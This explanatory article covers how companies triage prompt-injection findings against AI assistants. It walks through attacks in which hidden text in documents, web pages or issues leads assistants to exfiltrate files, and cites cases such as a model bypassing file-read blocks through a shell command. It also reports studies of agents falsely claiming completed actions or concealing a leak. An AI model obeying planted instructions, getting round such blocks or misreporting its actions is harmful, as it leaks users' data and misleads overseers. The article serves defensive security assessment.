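# Deciding whether a prompt-injection or RAG finding is a real security issue: permissions, reproducibility and stability across variants

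## What has to be decided, and the terms used

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker supplies words that the model treats as an instruction, although their source has no authority to instruct it. The term dates from 2022. Security researchers now regularly report such attacks on AI assistants, and the company behind the assistant has to assess each report. Until it does, the reported behaviour is only a finding, which means that someone claims it is a security problem. The first assessment, called triage, covers whether the claim is valid, what kind of problem it concerns and how urgent it is.

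In a typical finding, a company's staff use an assistant that can read their documents and send email. An outsider shares a document with an employee. The document contains a line, in white text on a white background, that tells the assistant to email a certain file to the outsider's address. Text like this, meant to change what the model does, is called the payload. The employee asks the assistant to summarize the document. The reporter attaches one screenshot, in which the assistant says at the end of its reply that it has sent the file.

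This may be a serious leak or nothing at all. A model can write "I have sent the file" when no email was sent, because the model only produces text and separate software sends mail. If an email did go out, the outsider may already have had access to the file. The employee may have asked for exactly this email earlier in the conversation, or clicked through a warning, without the screenshot showing it. The screenshot also doesn't show whether the reporter tried once or two hundred times, or whether the attack would still work if the employee had asked for a translation instead of a summary, or after the vendor's next model update.

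### How an application builds its prompt

At each step between the employee's request and the email, the application assembles a new prompt, the single text that the model receives. The prompt usually begins with the system instructions (or system prompt), in which the developer sets out the assistant's job and its limits. Descriptions of the available tools follow, then the conversation so far and the user's latest request. An application that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also searches a document collection for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt.

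A tool is a function that the application makes available to the model, such as opening a file, searching a mailbox, sending an email or running code. To call a tool, the model writes its name and arguments in an agreed format. When the application recognises this format, the application itself runs the function with whatever credentials it holds and adds the result to the prompt. The model then continues from the longer text. An agent is an application that lets the model repeat this loop and choose each call based on the last result.

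In the example, the employee's request leads to a call that opens the document, and the document's text, including the hidden line, enters the prompt. The model then writes one call to find the file and another to email it. Ordinary code carries out both calls and can log them. The reporter should have attached a log of those calls, or the email received in the outsider's inbox, instead of the screenshot.

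Nothing in the assembled prompt ranks the hidden line below the developer's instructions. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a fragment of database language into a web form, for example, and a badly written program passes it to the database as part of a command. The fix is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the typed text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Developers can mark off untrusted passages, train the model to prioritise certain instructions, or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but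 David C argues that they try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none, and that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

Prompt injection has a clean fix in some narrow cases. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of flaw that lead to security problems, gives an example in its entry *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. A small program takes two CWE identifiers from the user, inserts them into a sentence asking a chatbot to explain the difference, and prints the answer. If the user adds a request for a pirate poem to the second identifier, the program prints the explanation and then the poem. The developer can prevent this by accepting only input that consists of the letters "CWE", a hyphen and digits. This kind of fix doesn't work for a program that summarises documents, because a document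 may legitimately contain any sentence.

David C therefore recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges induces to act for them. In the example, the assistant can read the file but the outsider cannot. On this view, the designer should assume that the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. This worst-case assumption is sensible for design, but it does not measure the severity of a particular finding, because the reporter may have demonstrated far less access.

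### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the user who types the payload is also the attacker, so the question is what that person obtained that the product did not already allow. Sometimes it is very little. For example, the chat assistant in OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, would disclose its hidden system prompt to a logged-in user who asked in the right way. The public record of the flaw, one of those filed under CWE's entry, has a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, for a minor loss of confidentiality and no other direct harm.

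In indirect injection, the payload arrives in something the application processes, such as a document, web page, email or tool result. The attacker needs no access to the assistant, and the victim doesn't have to do anything unusual. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a database page that collects published flaws of this type, includes a much more serious example in the program MoviePilot, where instructions planted in web pages or torrent metadata could reach a tool that runs operating-system commands in an administrator's session. That flaw scores 8.7 on the same scale.

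Direct injection can be serious too, not just indirect injection. The same GCVE page lists a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, scored 9.2, where a crafted prompt could skip the step at which a human approves an action and then run Python code on the host machine. The damage depends on the tools the model can use, while the payload's route helps establish who the attacker could be.

A jailbreak gets a model to produce output that its maker trained or instructed it to withhold no matter who asks, such as directions for making a weapon. People often use the word interchangeably with "prompt injection", but injection concerns who may instruct the model rather than what it may output. An attack can be both, since a hidden line in a document may carry a jailbreak, but a user can also jailbreak a chatbot when no third party or private data is involved.

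Many jailbreaks result in a content issue, meaning output that is offensive, false or dangerous, without anyone having read, changed or done anything that a rule forbade them. Injection can have the same result. CWE calls the consequences of injection "entirely contextual" and lists as possible outcomes a racial slur and, where the model's output feeds a code interpreter, remote code execution. If the hidden line in the shared document had only made the summary rude, the company would have a content issue. If it had made the summary misstate the terms of a contract, the classification would be harder, because nothing would have leaked but somebody might sign the contract relying on the summary.

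### Vulnerability and weakness

Most disputes over classification are about the meaning of "vulnerability". The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program assigns identification numbers to publicly known vulnerabilities, and its definition is the nearest thing to a common standard. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) quote the definition, which describes a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can ...", with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A second formulation in the definition describes it as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

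Security policies are often implicit. Few vendors have written down that their assistant will not email internal files to strangers, but everyone who uses it assumes so. According to CWE's glossary, a product's security policy generally lies in its code or its programmers' assumptions. A triager therefore often has to put the rule into words before asking whether anyone broke it. A rule about who may read, change or do what is a security boundary, whether it is enforced or only promised. The CVE Program recommends against calling behaviour a vulnerability if it broke no such boundary and had no other security impact, however odd it looks.

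A weakness falls short of a vulnerability. CWE defines it as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". An unlocked window is a weakness even on the twentieth floor, where nobody can climb in. The relevant entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, published in November 2024. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model fail to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. By that wording, almost every assistant that reads documents has the weakness, so a report that shows only this establishes very little.

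The entry also has a mapping note on when to assign CWE-1427 to a vulnerability. The number fits when the fault lies in how the application neutralised the input while building the prompt. A different weakness may be the root cause if the application drew on third-party sources that it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection", or if the real concern is jailbreaking or sensitive information that got into the prompt by accident. Many people who assign the numbers are less strict. MoviePilot's flaw, for example, is a plain case of indirect injection, but its record lists only CWE-1427, so the label on a published record is a poor guide to what went wrong.

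Precedents are also few. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used language models to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and classed about 670 of them (0.52 per cent) as attacks on AI itself. Twice as many concerned ordinary flaws in the surrounding software. The automatic classifier will have made errors in both directions, but the order of magnitude is probably right. In November 2026, there were still only 29 records under CWE-1427.

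### Whether prompt injection is itself the vulnerability

In November 2025 two security practitioners, who are friends, argued this question in public. Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, wrote as a bug bounty hunter, someone whom companies pay for valid reports. His claim is that injection is nearly always a delivery mechanism, and that the vulnerability is whatever the application lets the model do afterwards. (He puts "nearly always" at about 95 per cent, which is an impression and not a count.)

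Thacker's example is an assistant that summarises email. An attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction for the assistant, and the user later asks for a summary. The assistant can then leak the summary in several ways. It may include an image in its reply whose web address contains the summary, so that the user's browser sends the summary to the attacker's server when it loads the image. It may email the summary to the attacker. Or it may fetch a web page at an address that contains the summary. Although the payloads are nearly identical, the fixes are very different. For images, the developer can allow only trusted domains or ask the user before loading; for email, the developer can require the user to approve each outgoing message; for web pages, the developer can limit the assistant to addresses that the user supplied. Because each fix leaves the other two leaks possible,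 Thacker infers that they are separate bugs.

Thacker allows for exceptions. Suppose an AI analyst reads security logs and raises alerts, and an attacker writes a line into the logs that makes it ignore a real intrusion. An approval step would not help, because the harm is a missing alert, and having a human check every log entry would make the AI analyst pointless. Thacker accepts that the injection is the vulnerability in this case. The misstated contract summary seems to be a similar case, at least when people act on the summary without reading the contract.

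Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replied that prompt injection is a vulnerability whether or not anyone can fix it. He compares it to the Pope's closeness to crowds of strangers, which is a vulnerability even though his office requires it. He also points out that SQL injection comes from mixing instructions with data too, and nobody dismisses it as a mere delivery mechanism. He worries that once engineers accept the problem as "how LLMs work", they will stop looking for designs that avoid it, such as cryptographically signed instructions.

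SQL injection is a weaker precedent than it looks. A program open to it contains a definite mistake that the developer had a known way to avoid. David C considers the comparison dangerous for that reason, and Miessler himself concedes in a note that ordinary language has nothing like the parameterised query. But under the CVE definition, a flaw is a vulnerability if someone can exploit it to do harm, whether or not a fix exists. Miessler is therefore right that having to live with a problem doesn't stop it from being a vulnerability.

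The CWE catalogue partly supports both Miessler and Thacker. It defines a chain as a sequence in which one weakness makes the next possible, and its glossary equates the first link with the root cause. It describes one published flaw, in a library that generates database queries, as a chain from prompt injection to arbitrary Python code execution. That makes prompt injection the root cause, as Miessler would. But the catalogue lists "prompt injection" only as an "attack-oriented term", for an attack that may result from the weakness it is listed under or from others. A separate entry, CWE-1426, covers products that act on a model's output without properly validating it, which is close to what Thacker means by the real bug.

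For a triager, the dispute matters mainly for identifying duplicates and choosing repairs. If the company already has a ticket called "prompt injection" about leaking images when the shared-document finding comes in, a triager who thinks of injection as the bug will close the new report as a duplicate, and the email route will stay open. Thacker complains that this happens to him and his friends. He has money at stake, but the reasoning holds regardless, and the CVE Program likewise tells its members to consider whether a developer could fix each problem independently. A triager who blames the injection may also be content with a new line in the system prompt, while one who blames the unapproved email will ask for a confirmation step.

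The dispute matters much less when deciding whether to accept the report. Miessler grants that bounty programmes receive many submissions that show an injection but no way to exploit it, and that reports to these programmes need to demonstrate a specific attack and impact. So Miessler and Thacker would both send back a report that shows only that the model followed a planted instruction. Thacker's advice on titles works under either view. He recommends naming the effect and the component, as in "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent", and describing the injection as the way in.

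### The questions in order

Triage of the shared-document finding starts with checking what the outsider gained. If the outsider could already open the file, or if no email went out, there is no leak to investigate. This is usually the easiest thing to check, since it needs the sharing settings and a mail log but no experiments with the model.

If the attacker has made a real gain, the tester still has to show that the payload caused it. An assistant that attaches the file whenever anyone asks for a summary would have sent it without the hidden line. That would still be a fault, perhaps a worse one, but it would need a different fix.

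How often the attack works is worth measuring only after cause and gain are settled, because otherwise the result may be a precise rate for the wrong event. The success rate is the number of successful runs divided by the total number of runs. Each run starts from a fresh session under the same recorded configuration and counts as a success if a chosen observable event occurs, such as the arrival of the email. CWE advises running the same test case several times because models are non-deterministic. For the same reason, one success doesn't show that the attack is reliable, and one failure by the triager doesn't refute the reporter.

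The last question is how stable the effect is across changes in the payload's wording, the type of file that carries it, the employee's request, the rest of the conversation, and the model version. An effect that appears nine times in ten with one exact sentence and one exact request may disappear when the employee phrases the request differently. It may also persist across every variation, in which case filtering out that sentence would not fix the problem. Model version needs particular care because vendors replace models often, and a hidden line that had no effect in September may work in October even if the application's own code hasn't changed. CWE recommends testing again each time the model or its weights change.

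## What the attacker gains beyond existing permissions

An outsider who is already on a file's sharing list gains nothing new when the assistant emails them the file, even if it does so in all of a hundred runs. Checking the sharing list takes a minute, while a hundred careful runs can take a tester a day.

### Comparing access before and after the attack

The triager starts by listing the parties. The shared-document finding has four: the outsider who wrote the payload, the employee who asked for the summary, the account under which the assistant opens files and sends mail, and the service's other tenants, meaning other customers whose data the same vendor hosts. For each party, the triager writes down what it could read, change or trigger before the attack, and what the evidence shows it could read, change or trigger afterwards. The claimed impact is whatever appears on the attacker's second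 list but not on the first:

gain = (access after the attack) − (access before the attack)

The minus sign removes items from a list, so the attacker gains nothing if the two lists are identical. The other parties' rows show who lost something and where the access came from.

| Party | Before the attack | After the attack, on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Can edit the shared document; cannot open the file | Has a copy of the file; has caused an email to leave the employee's mailbox |
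| Employee | Can read the file and send email | Same access, but did not request the email |
| Assistant's account | Can read the employee's files and send email for the employee | Same access |
| Other tenants | No access to the company's files | No change |

Either of the outsider's two gains would count on its own. The lists cover changes and triggered actions as well as reading, because an attacker who can delete the employee's calendar entries has gained something even without reading anything.

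The "before" list is incomplete if it leaves out access through a public link, a group membership, or a request the attacker could make to the same service without the assistant. If any logged-in customer can fetch a record through the product's ordinary interface, an assistant that reveals the record gives the attacker nothing new, although the ordinary interface may need its own report. The list is too long if it includes things the attacker could only have requested from someone who could refuse, such as the file the outsider could always have asked the employee to send.

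The "after" list should contain only what happened. In a post about its bug bounty programme, GitHub tells researchers that a report is incomplete if it claims "this could lead to" some harm without showing it.

Comparing permissions works poorly for deception. *LLM Prompt Injection*, a primer for developers, treats injection as a risk when untrusted input meets "impactful functionality", such as access to other people's data or the power to change something. It makes an exception for deceiving the user, which needs only the untrusted input. The misstated contract summary is an example. The outsider could always have put false statements in the document, but now the falsehood appears as the assistant's own summary. A triager should record that separately, because a permission table won't show it.

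### Configured, effective and used permissions

An administrator may have given the assistant far more access than it had in the session under review, and the attack may have used only a little of the session's access. Suppose the settings let the assistant read all 12,000 files in a company's store, but its credential for this session covered only one project folder with 40 files, and the attack opened one of them. The reporter has demonstrated a gain of one file. The demonstrated gain rises towards 40 files if a tester can make the same attack fetch others from the folder. The rest of the 12,000 files matter only if the payload can also get the assistant a broader credential.

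The configured permissions are in the administrator's settings, the list of connected tools and the consent screen that the user accepted. The effective permissions depend on the access token, the credential that the assistant presents to a service such as the mail system. An access token carries scopes, which name the operations it permits, such as reading mail but not sending it. The triager needs the access token issued for that run, or the service's record of it, to see whom it represents, which service accepts it, what its scopes are and when it expires. Network rules, approval steps and the machine where the assistant runs code can also narrow or widen the effective permissions. Asking the assistant to open a harmless test file outside the folder it is allowed to read is a better check than reading the settings page, because the attempt sometimes succeeds when it should fail.

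*30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (Willison, 2026), a running collection of such cases, describes two where the settings were misleading. By default, Google's coding environment Antigravity blocked its model from opening files on a project's ignore list, which often contain passwords. When the security firm PromptArmor attacked it through a planted web page, the model couldn't open a protected file with its file-reading tools, so it used a shell command instead. Salesforce's assistant could load images only from approved domains, but the registration of one of those domains had lapsed. Researchers registered it and received customer data in their server's logs. In both cases, a triager who relied on the settings would have closed a valid report.

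The evidence of which permissions the attack used is in logs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends recording who started the task, which agent carried it out, each tool action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. The guide also separates attempted actions from completed effects. If the assistant's log contains the call to send the email but the mail server rejected the message, the outsider gained nothing, even though the payload influenced the assistant. The record from the affected system, here the mail server, is therefore better evidence of what the attacker gained than the assistant's log.

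Permission to send email does not authorise every email an assistant sends, although developers sometimes cite that permission when they answer a report. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. Similarly, in the shared document case, the assistant could send email, but the employee had asked only for a summary. In any case, the comparison concerns the outsider's permissions, and the outsider had none over that mailbox.

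### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler could save debugging output to any file the user named. The operators also let the compiler write to a system directory so it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

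Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence from the operators. It was supposed to use the licence to write statistics and only the user's authority to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority to use for each write. The code for writing debugging output was correct until the operators added the licence.

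The assistant in the shared-document finding is in the same position as the compiler. It has the employee's authority, but the outsider supplies the file name and the address. Before-and-after lists show this, because the outsider's row changes while the assistant's stays the same.

Some assistants instead act through a service account, a single identity that the application uses for everyone. If that account can read every personnel record, any employee who gets the assistant to fetch a colleague's record gains access, and direct injection becomes a real attack. *LLM Prompt Injection* recommends that the assistant use the same session or access token as the person asking. This removes the employee's gain, because the assistant can no longer read more than the employee can. It doesn't stop the outsider, who wants the employee's access. In the case that eSecurity Planet's *GitHub Copilot Flaw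 Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak* describes, the chat assistant answered with the permissions of the user asking, so an attacker's text could reach that user's private code.

Shared workspaces make it harder to tell whose authority an agent is acting under. ZenML's *Agentic security principles for AI powered development tools*, a summary of GitHub's design rules, raises this question for a coding agent when one person files an issue (a bug report or request) and another assigns the agent to it. GitHub says in the bounty rules for Copilot, its coding assistant, that anyone who can assign issues in a repository (a project's store of code) can assign the agent, which then works with that repository's access. The comparison therefore needs separate rows for an outsider who files an issue and the person who assigns the agent.

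Hardy's colleagues first let the compiler declare which authority it was using for each request. That grew complicated, and he came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and nobody could use the billing file just by knowing its name. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends the same approach for AI agents. An assistant with a reference to the shared document and no general file search could still write a false summary of it, but it couldn't fetch another file for the outsider.

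*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, a later paper by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally relates confused deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence trusted results. So a permission table isn't enough to prove that the assistant was a confused deputy; someone must also show that the outsider's text influenced the call.

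### Two quick tests of a system's design

Before doing the full comparison, a triager can check whether the attack is plausible. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can read private data, it takes in content an attacker could have written, and it can send information outside. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails. The shared-document assistant meets all three. GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI programs to tools, also met them because it let an agent read public issues that anyone may file, open the user's private repositories, and publish what it found there in a proposed code change.

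The outward channel is the condition people most often miss. According to Willison's collection, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and these emails could leak data even though they never left the user's inbox. They could contain images from outside servers, and opening an email sent those servers a request that could carry data. Before answering "no" to the third condition, a triager should check images, links, web searches and every domain on the approved list.

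The test covers only theft. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, concedes this himself and welcomes a broader rule from Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) names three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of the three within one session. If a task needs all three, the agent should have human supervision or some other reliable check. "Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a calendar or a database, so the rule covers destructive actions as well as leaks.

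Meta gives the example of an email assistant that an attacker tries to turn against its user with a spam message. Letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders removes untrusted input (A). Running it in a test environment without real data removes access to private data (B). Requiring a person to approve each new message, or restricting the recipients, removes the attacker's ability to send data out (C). If the company says that an approval step removes C, a triager can first check the logs for an email sent without approval.

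Both tests describe what a system makes possible, so even when a system meets every condition, a report still has to demonstrate what the attacker gains. A system with only two of Meta's properties can also cause trouble. Meta says the rule doesn't cover excessive privileges, agents' ordinary mistakes or misinformation in an answer, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Meta also doesn't explain whether an agent changes state when it saves a note to its own memory. OpenAI's guide lists poisoned memory as an attack to test for, because the influence can carry over to later tasks or other users. A check that looks at one session at a time could miss a payload that saves a note in one session and relies on it in a later one.

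### Four common cases

| Case | Attacker's access before | What the attack adds | First judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user injects text into their own session and sees their own data | The same data | Nothing | No gain |
| A user makes an assistant on a service account return a colleague's record | Their own records | The colleague's record | Real gain, with the account's permissions as the likely cause |
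| An outsider's text proposes an action, and the victim accepts a confirmation prompt | None in the victim's account | One action, after a click | Depends on what the prompt displayed |
| An outsider's text runs a command after the user has turned confirmations off | None on the victim's machine | The command's effect | Real gain, but no evidence that the attack got round a confirmation |

In the first case, "own session" should mean that nothing outside the session changed. GitHub's Copilot rules exclude reports in which a user reads model names and versions, changes their own telemetry setting or gets more usage than they paid for. The same rules accept reports of a billing flaw that consumes another organisation's allowance or exposes another customer's payment data. A user who attacks their own session and ends up running code on the vendor's server has also gone well beyond that session.

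To test an assistant that uses a service account, the tester creates a record that only user account B may read, signs in as user account A, and asks the assistant for the record. Still signed in as A, the tester then requests it through the product's ordinary interface. If only the assistant returns the record, it has given A access that A did not already have. If both return it, the product has an access-control fault that anyone could exploit without a language model. If the assistant searches a document collection, the test must also cover permissions on individual documents.

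Confirmation prompts cause more argument. GitHub's position on Copilot is "Copilot proposes; you decide", and a reporter has to show a change taking effect without the normally required confirmation. This makes sense as a rule about where the control is, but it overstates how carefully people decide at the prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

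Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers were also working in somebody else's test environment, where a mistake would not harm them, and people may be more careful with their own files. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to these conditions, and it fits what Willison calls confirmation fatigue. A click is therefore weak evidence that the victim understood the action.

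The wording of the approval prompt matters more. OpenAI's guide recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it touches and the destination. If the employee saw the file's name and the outsider's address and pressed "Send", the control worked as designed, even if they clicked hastily. If the prompt only offered a choice to allow the mail tool, the employee had no real chance to refuse this email. If the payload made the prompt describe a different email from the one sent, the attacker bypassed the control. A reporter should therefore attach a screenshot of the prompt.

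In the fourth case, the user had already chosen to work without confirmation prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default, in which the agent asked before every file write and shell command, and warns against skipping these checks outside isolated environments. In Anthropic's 2026 figures, a quarter of interactive sessions still started with the checks off. An outsider who runs a command in such a session gains a great deal, and the setting doesn't reduce the victim's loss. But the report doesn't show that the confirmation control failed, which is why Anthropic's reporting rules have an exclusion for auto-accept mode. That reasoning wouldn't apply if the payload had switched the checks off, or if the product had started in that mode without the user choosing it. The triager should record which mode was on when the run started and any change to it.

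How serious a gain is belongs to a later step, where a scale such as Microsoft's severity table applies.

### When the user chose the content

GitHub goes further than most companies in treating the victim's choice as decisive. Its post on the bounty programme describes a "shared responsibility" model, in which users decide which repositories, issues and code to trust. If an attack requires the victim to seek out the attacker's material, such as by asking an AI tool to analyse untrusted code, "the security boundary is the user's decision to trust that content". Its examples include prompt injection through content the user chose to give an AI tool, and malicious code in a repository the user copied.

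There is a good case for this, since GitHub hosts more than 600 million repositories and cannot vouch for their contents. Programmers have long understood that running a stranger's code is dangerous. If GitHub treated each hostile repository as a flaw in its platform, it would receive endless reports and have nothing to fix. It also has a practical motive, since it says that reports without demonstrated impact have increased sharply and that some programmes have shut down under the load. In the post, GitHub still asks for ways to bypass a real security control that affect users "without requiring them to actively trust malicious content".

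The argument assumes that a person chooses what the agent reads, but some agents read outsiders' text without anyone choosing it. GitHub says in its documentation on Copilot's cloud agent that automations run on a schedule or in response to events, without a person starting each task, and that input from untrusted users could become part of the prompt. Willison (2026), in the post *Clinejection*, reports on an attack that compromised the production releases of Cline, a coding tool, by prompting the agent that sorted its incoming issues. Whoever set up that agent had agreed to process issues in general, but nobody had read the malicious issue and decided to trust it.

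According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the agent limits who can give it a task by responding only to users with write permission and ignoring other people's comments. But when a maintainer assigns it an issue that an outsider wrote, the outsider's text still reaches the model. GitHub accepts this, and relies on the agent's confinement to one repository and on human review of its changes. Compared with what they could do before, the outsider gains only a small influence over a draft. They would gain much more if the agent reached a secret in another repository, or a protected branch without the required review, and GitHub's Copilot rules accept reports of either.

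A person can also choose a page without being able to see everything on it. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a payload in a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. The payload was in a hidden comment, a feature GitHub supports, so the page didn't display it, but Copilot Chat read it. The user had chosen to ask about the pull request, but reviewing it first, as GitHub's post expects users to do, would not have revealed the instruction. GitHub fixed the flaw.

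A user who agrees to have a document read hasn't agreed to every instruction in it, even if they have access to all the data involved. Willison's collection includes an attack on Notion, a workspace application, in which a PDF with white text on a white background made the agent put a confidential client list into a web search directed at an attacker's server. A user who asked for a summary of that PDF hadn't agreed to disclose the client list. GitHub's narrower rules for Copilot handle this better than its general post because they don't treat the user's choice of content as an excuse for every later effect. Under those rules, GitHub rejects reports that only show untrusted content influencing the output, but may accept injection that exposes data across repositories or customers, bypasses an authorisation rule, or acts without a required confirmation.

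For GitHub's MCP server, however, a reporter has to show the server returning data or performing an action that the user's own token should not permit. The attack in which an agent published private code would fail this test, since the user's token gave access to the code. It passes the before-and-after comparison, since the person who filed the issue could not read the code beforehand. GitHub's test is reasonable for the team that maintains the server, but it only checks whether the server exceeded its authority, not whether the attacker gained anything. A triager should record the gain as real, and then work out whether the server, the AI program that combined the tools, or the user's own configuration could have prevented it.

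## Confirming that the payload caused the effect

Even if an email reached the outsider, the hidden line may not have caused it. To find out, the tester chooses an observable event that counts as success, then compares runs with and without the payload.

### Choosing a success check

A good success check is an event that software outside the model records. The tester should write the check down before the first run, because it is easy to pick something odd the assistant did and call it success afterwards. For the shared document, the check could be that an email from the employee's mailbox arrives at a test address and contains a marker from the protected file.

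The marker is a random string that the tester puts in the data the attacker should not see, and nowhere else. If it were also in the payload, an assistant that merely quoted the payload would appear to have leaked the file. Nobody can guess 32 random characters, so if the string turns up in the outsider's inbox, the file's contents got there. In a simple version of this test, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, Network and Distributed System Security Symposium 2026) put a secret key in the system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and counted an attack as successful if the key appeared in the response. A tester with several protected files should give each its own marker, to see which one leaked. A missing marker does not prove that nothing leaked, because the assistant may have paraphrased the file or encoded the string, so someone should read the outgoing message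 before scoring the run as a failure.

| Claimed effect | Success check | What can mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker saw protected data | The marker appears somewhere the attacker can read | The attacker could already read a copy of the marker |
| The assistant used a tool | A server-side log entry with the tool's arguments and result | The user's own task needs the same tool |
| Data left for an outside server | A request carrying the marker arrives at a test endpoint, at an address unique to that run | A link preview or security scanner fetched the address without any data |
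| The assistant changed a record | The record differs before and after the run | The user or another program changed it |

Testers can badly overestimate an attack's success rate if they check only the tool's name in the logs. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a set of injection tests that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. Many of the users' legitimate tasks also needed that tool, so an agent that ignored the payload and did the user's task still counted as compromised. When Shaw rescored the logs of 258 attack runs, the success rate fell from 21.7 per cent by tool name alone to 1.2 per cent when the arguments also had to match the attacker's goal. This is one independent researcher's preprint about one set of tests, so the size of the gap may not be typical, but testers can make the same mistake with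 any assistant that sends email for its user. The check for the shared document should therefore require a single executed call with the outsider's address as the recipient and the protected file as the attachment.

A check can also be too strict. *AgentArmor* (2025) criticises AgentDojo, a widely used set of injection tests, for counting an attack as successful only if the environment changes exactly as the attacker intended. If an agent forwards all the unread emails except one, or misspells the attacker's address, the attack counts as a failure. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that four of five benchmarks rely mainly on such yes-or-no checks and warns that they miss many attacks. A triager should record near misses separately. An email with the right attachment and a misspelt address hasn't given the outsider anything, but it is good evidence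 that the payload influenced the assistant.

Some runs are ambiguous even with a log. *LivePI* (2026), another injection benchmark, doesn't count an attack as successful merely because the injected text appears in an email or a tool's output, so a summary that quotes the hidden line is not a success. *COPEX* (2026) counts an agent as manipulated if it makes the attacker's tool call, even if it then announces that it has detected an injection.

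The tester also has to confirm that the payload reached the model. In the tests Shaw audited, a mismatch in a text field kept 39 of the 43 payloads out of the agent's environment, yet the software counted all 43 as attacks. The original tests reported an attack success rate of 62.8 per cent against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When Shaw delivered all the payloads and checked the arguments, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none. These payloads were subtle, and Shaw doesn't claim that the model would resist cruder ones. For the shared document, the tester should check that the hidden line appears in the text the document tool returned, since some converters drop white text.

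### Why the model's own statement is not evidence

Many reports rely on the assistant's own statements, such as "I have sent the file" or "Here are my system instructions". *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents falsely claim to have done something. It used 9,876 recorded runs in which agents from eight model families handled simulated customer-service requests, and a database showed what each agent had done. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of those (36 per cent), the agent's last message claimed a completed action, such as a refund, that had not happened. The share was 45 per cent for airline tasks and 47 per cent for retail, but 3 per cent for telecom, where the simulated user could check the result independently.

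Advani sorted the closing messages by matching phrases, and a manual check of 200 messages agreed with the sorting in 91.5 per cent of cases. The agents weren't under attack, so the figures don't give a rate for assistants under injection. They are enough to show that testers can't rely on the sentence "I have sent the file" to confirm that an injection succeeded.

An invented system prompt is harder to recognise. Many system prompts begin with a role and continue with rules about tone and forbidden topics, so a model told to "show me your instructions" can write a convincing fake. Getting the same text in several sessions doesn't prove that it's real, because the model may make the same guess each time. The vendor can compare the text with the real prompt. An outside reporter can look for a checkable detail that the model could not have guessed, such as the name of an undocumented tool that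 turns out to work. If the reporter can configure their own copy of the product, they can put a marker in its instructions and check whether the output includes it. The same applies to files, since an assistant that has seen only the title "Q3 salary review" can write a plausible salary table without opening the file.

The assistant's silence is no better as evidence that an attack failed. In Shaw's study, only one attack succeeded against the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The agent sent the data out, then told the user only that the requested task was complete. One case is too few to estimate how often this happens, but a triager who read only the final replies would have missed the attack.

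### Control runs

Even a well-chosen event may have another cause, so the tester needs runs without the payload that are otherwise identical. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work at a command line, runs every task both without an attack and with each compatible attack, to isolate the injection's effect. A tester can use the same design on a small scale during triage.

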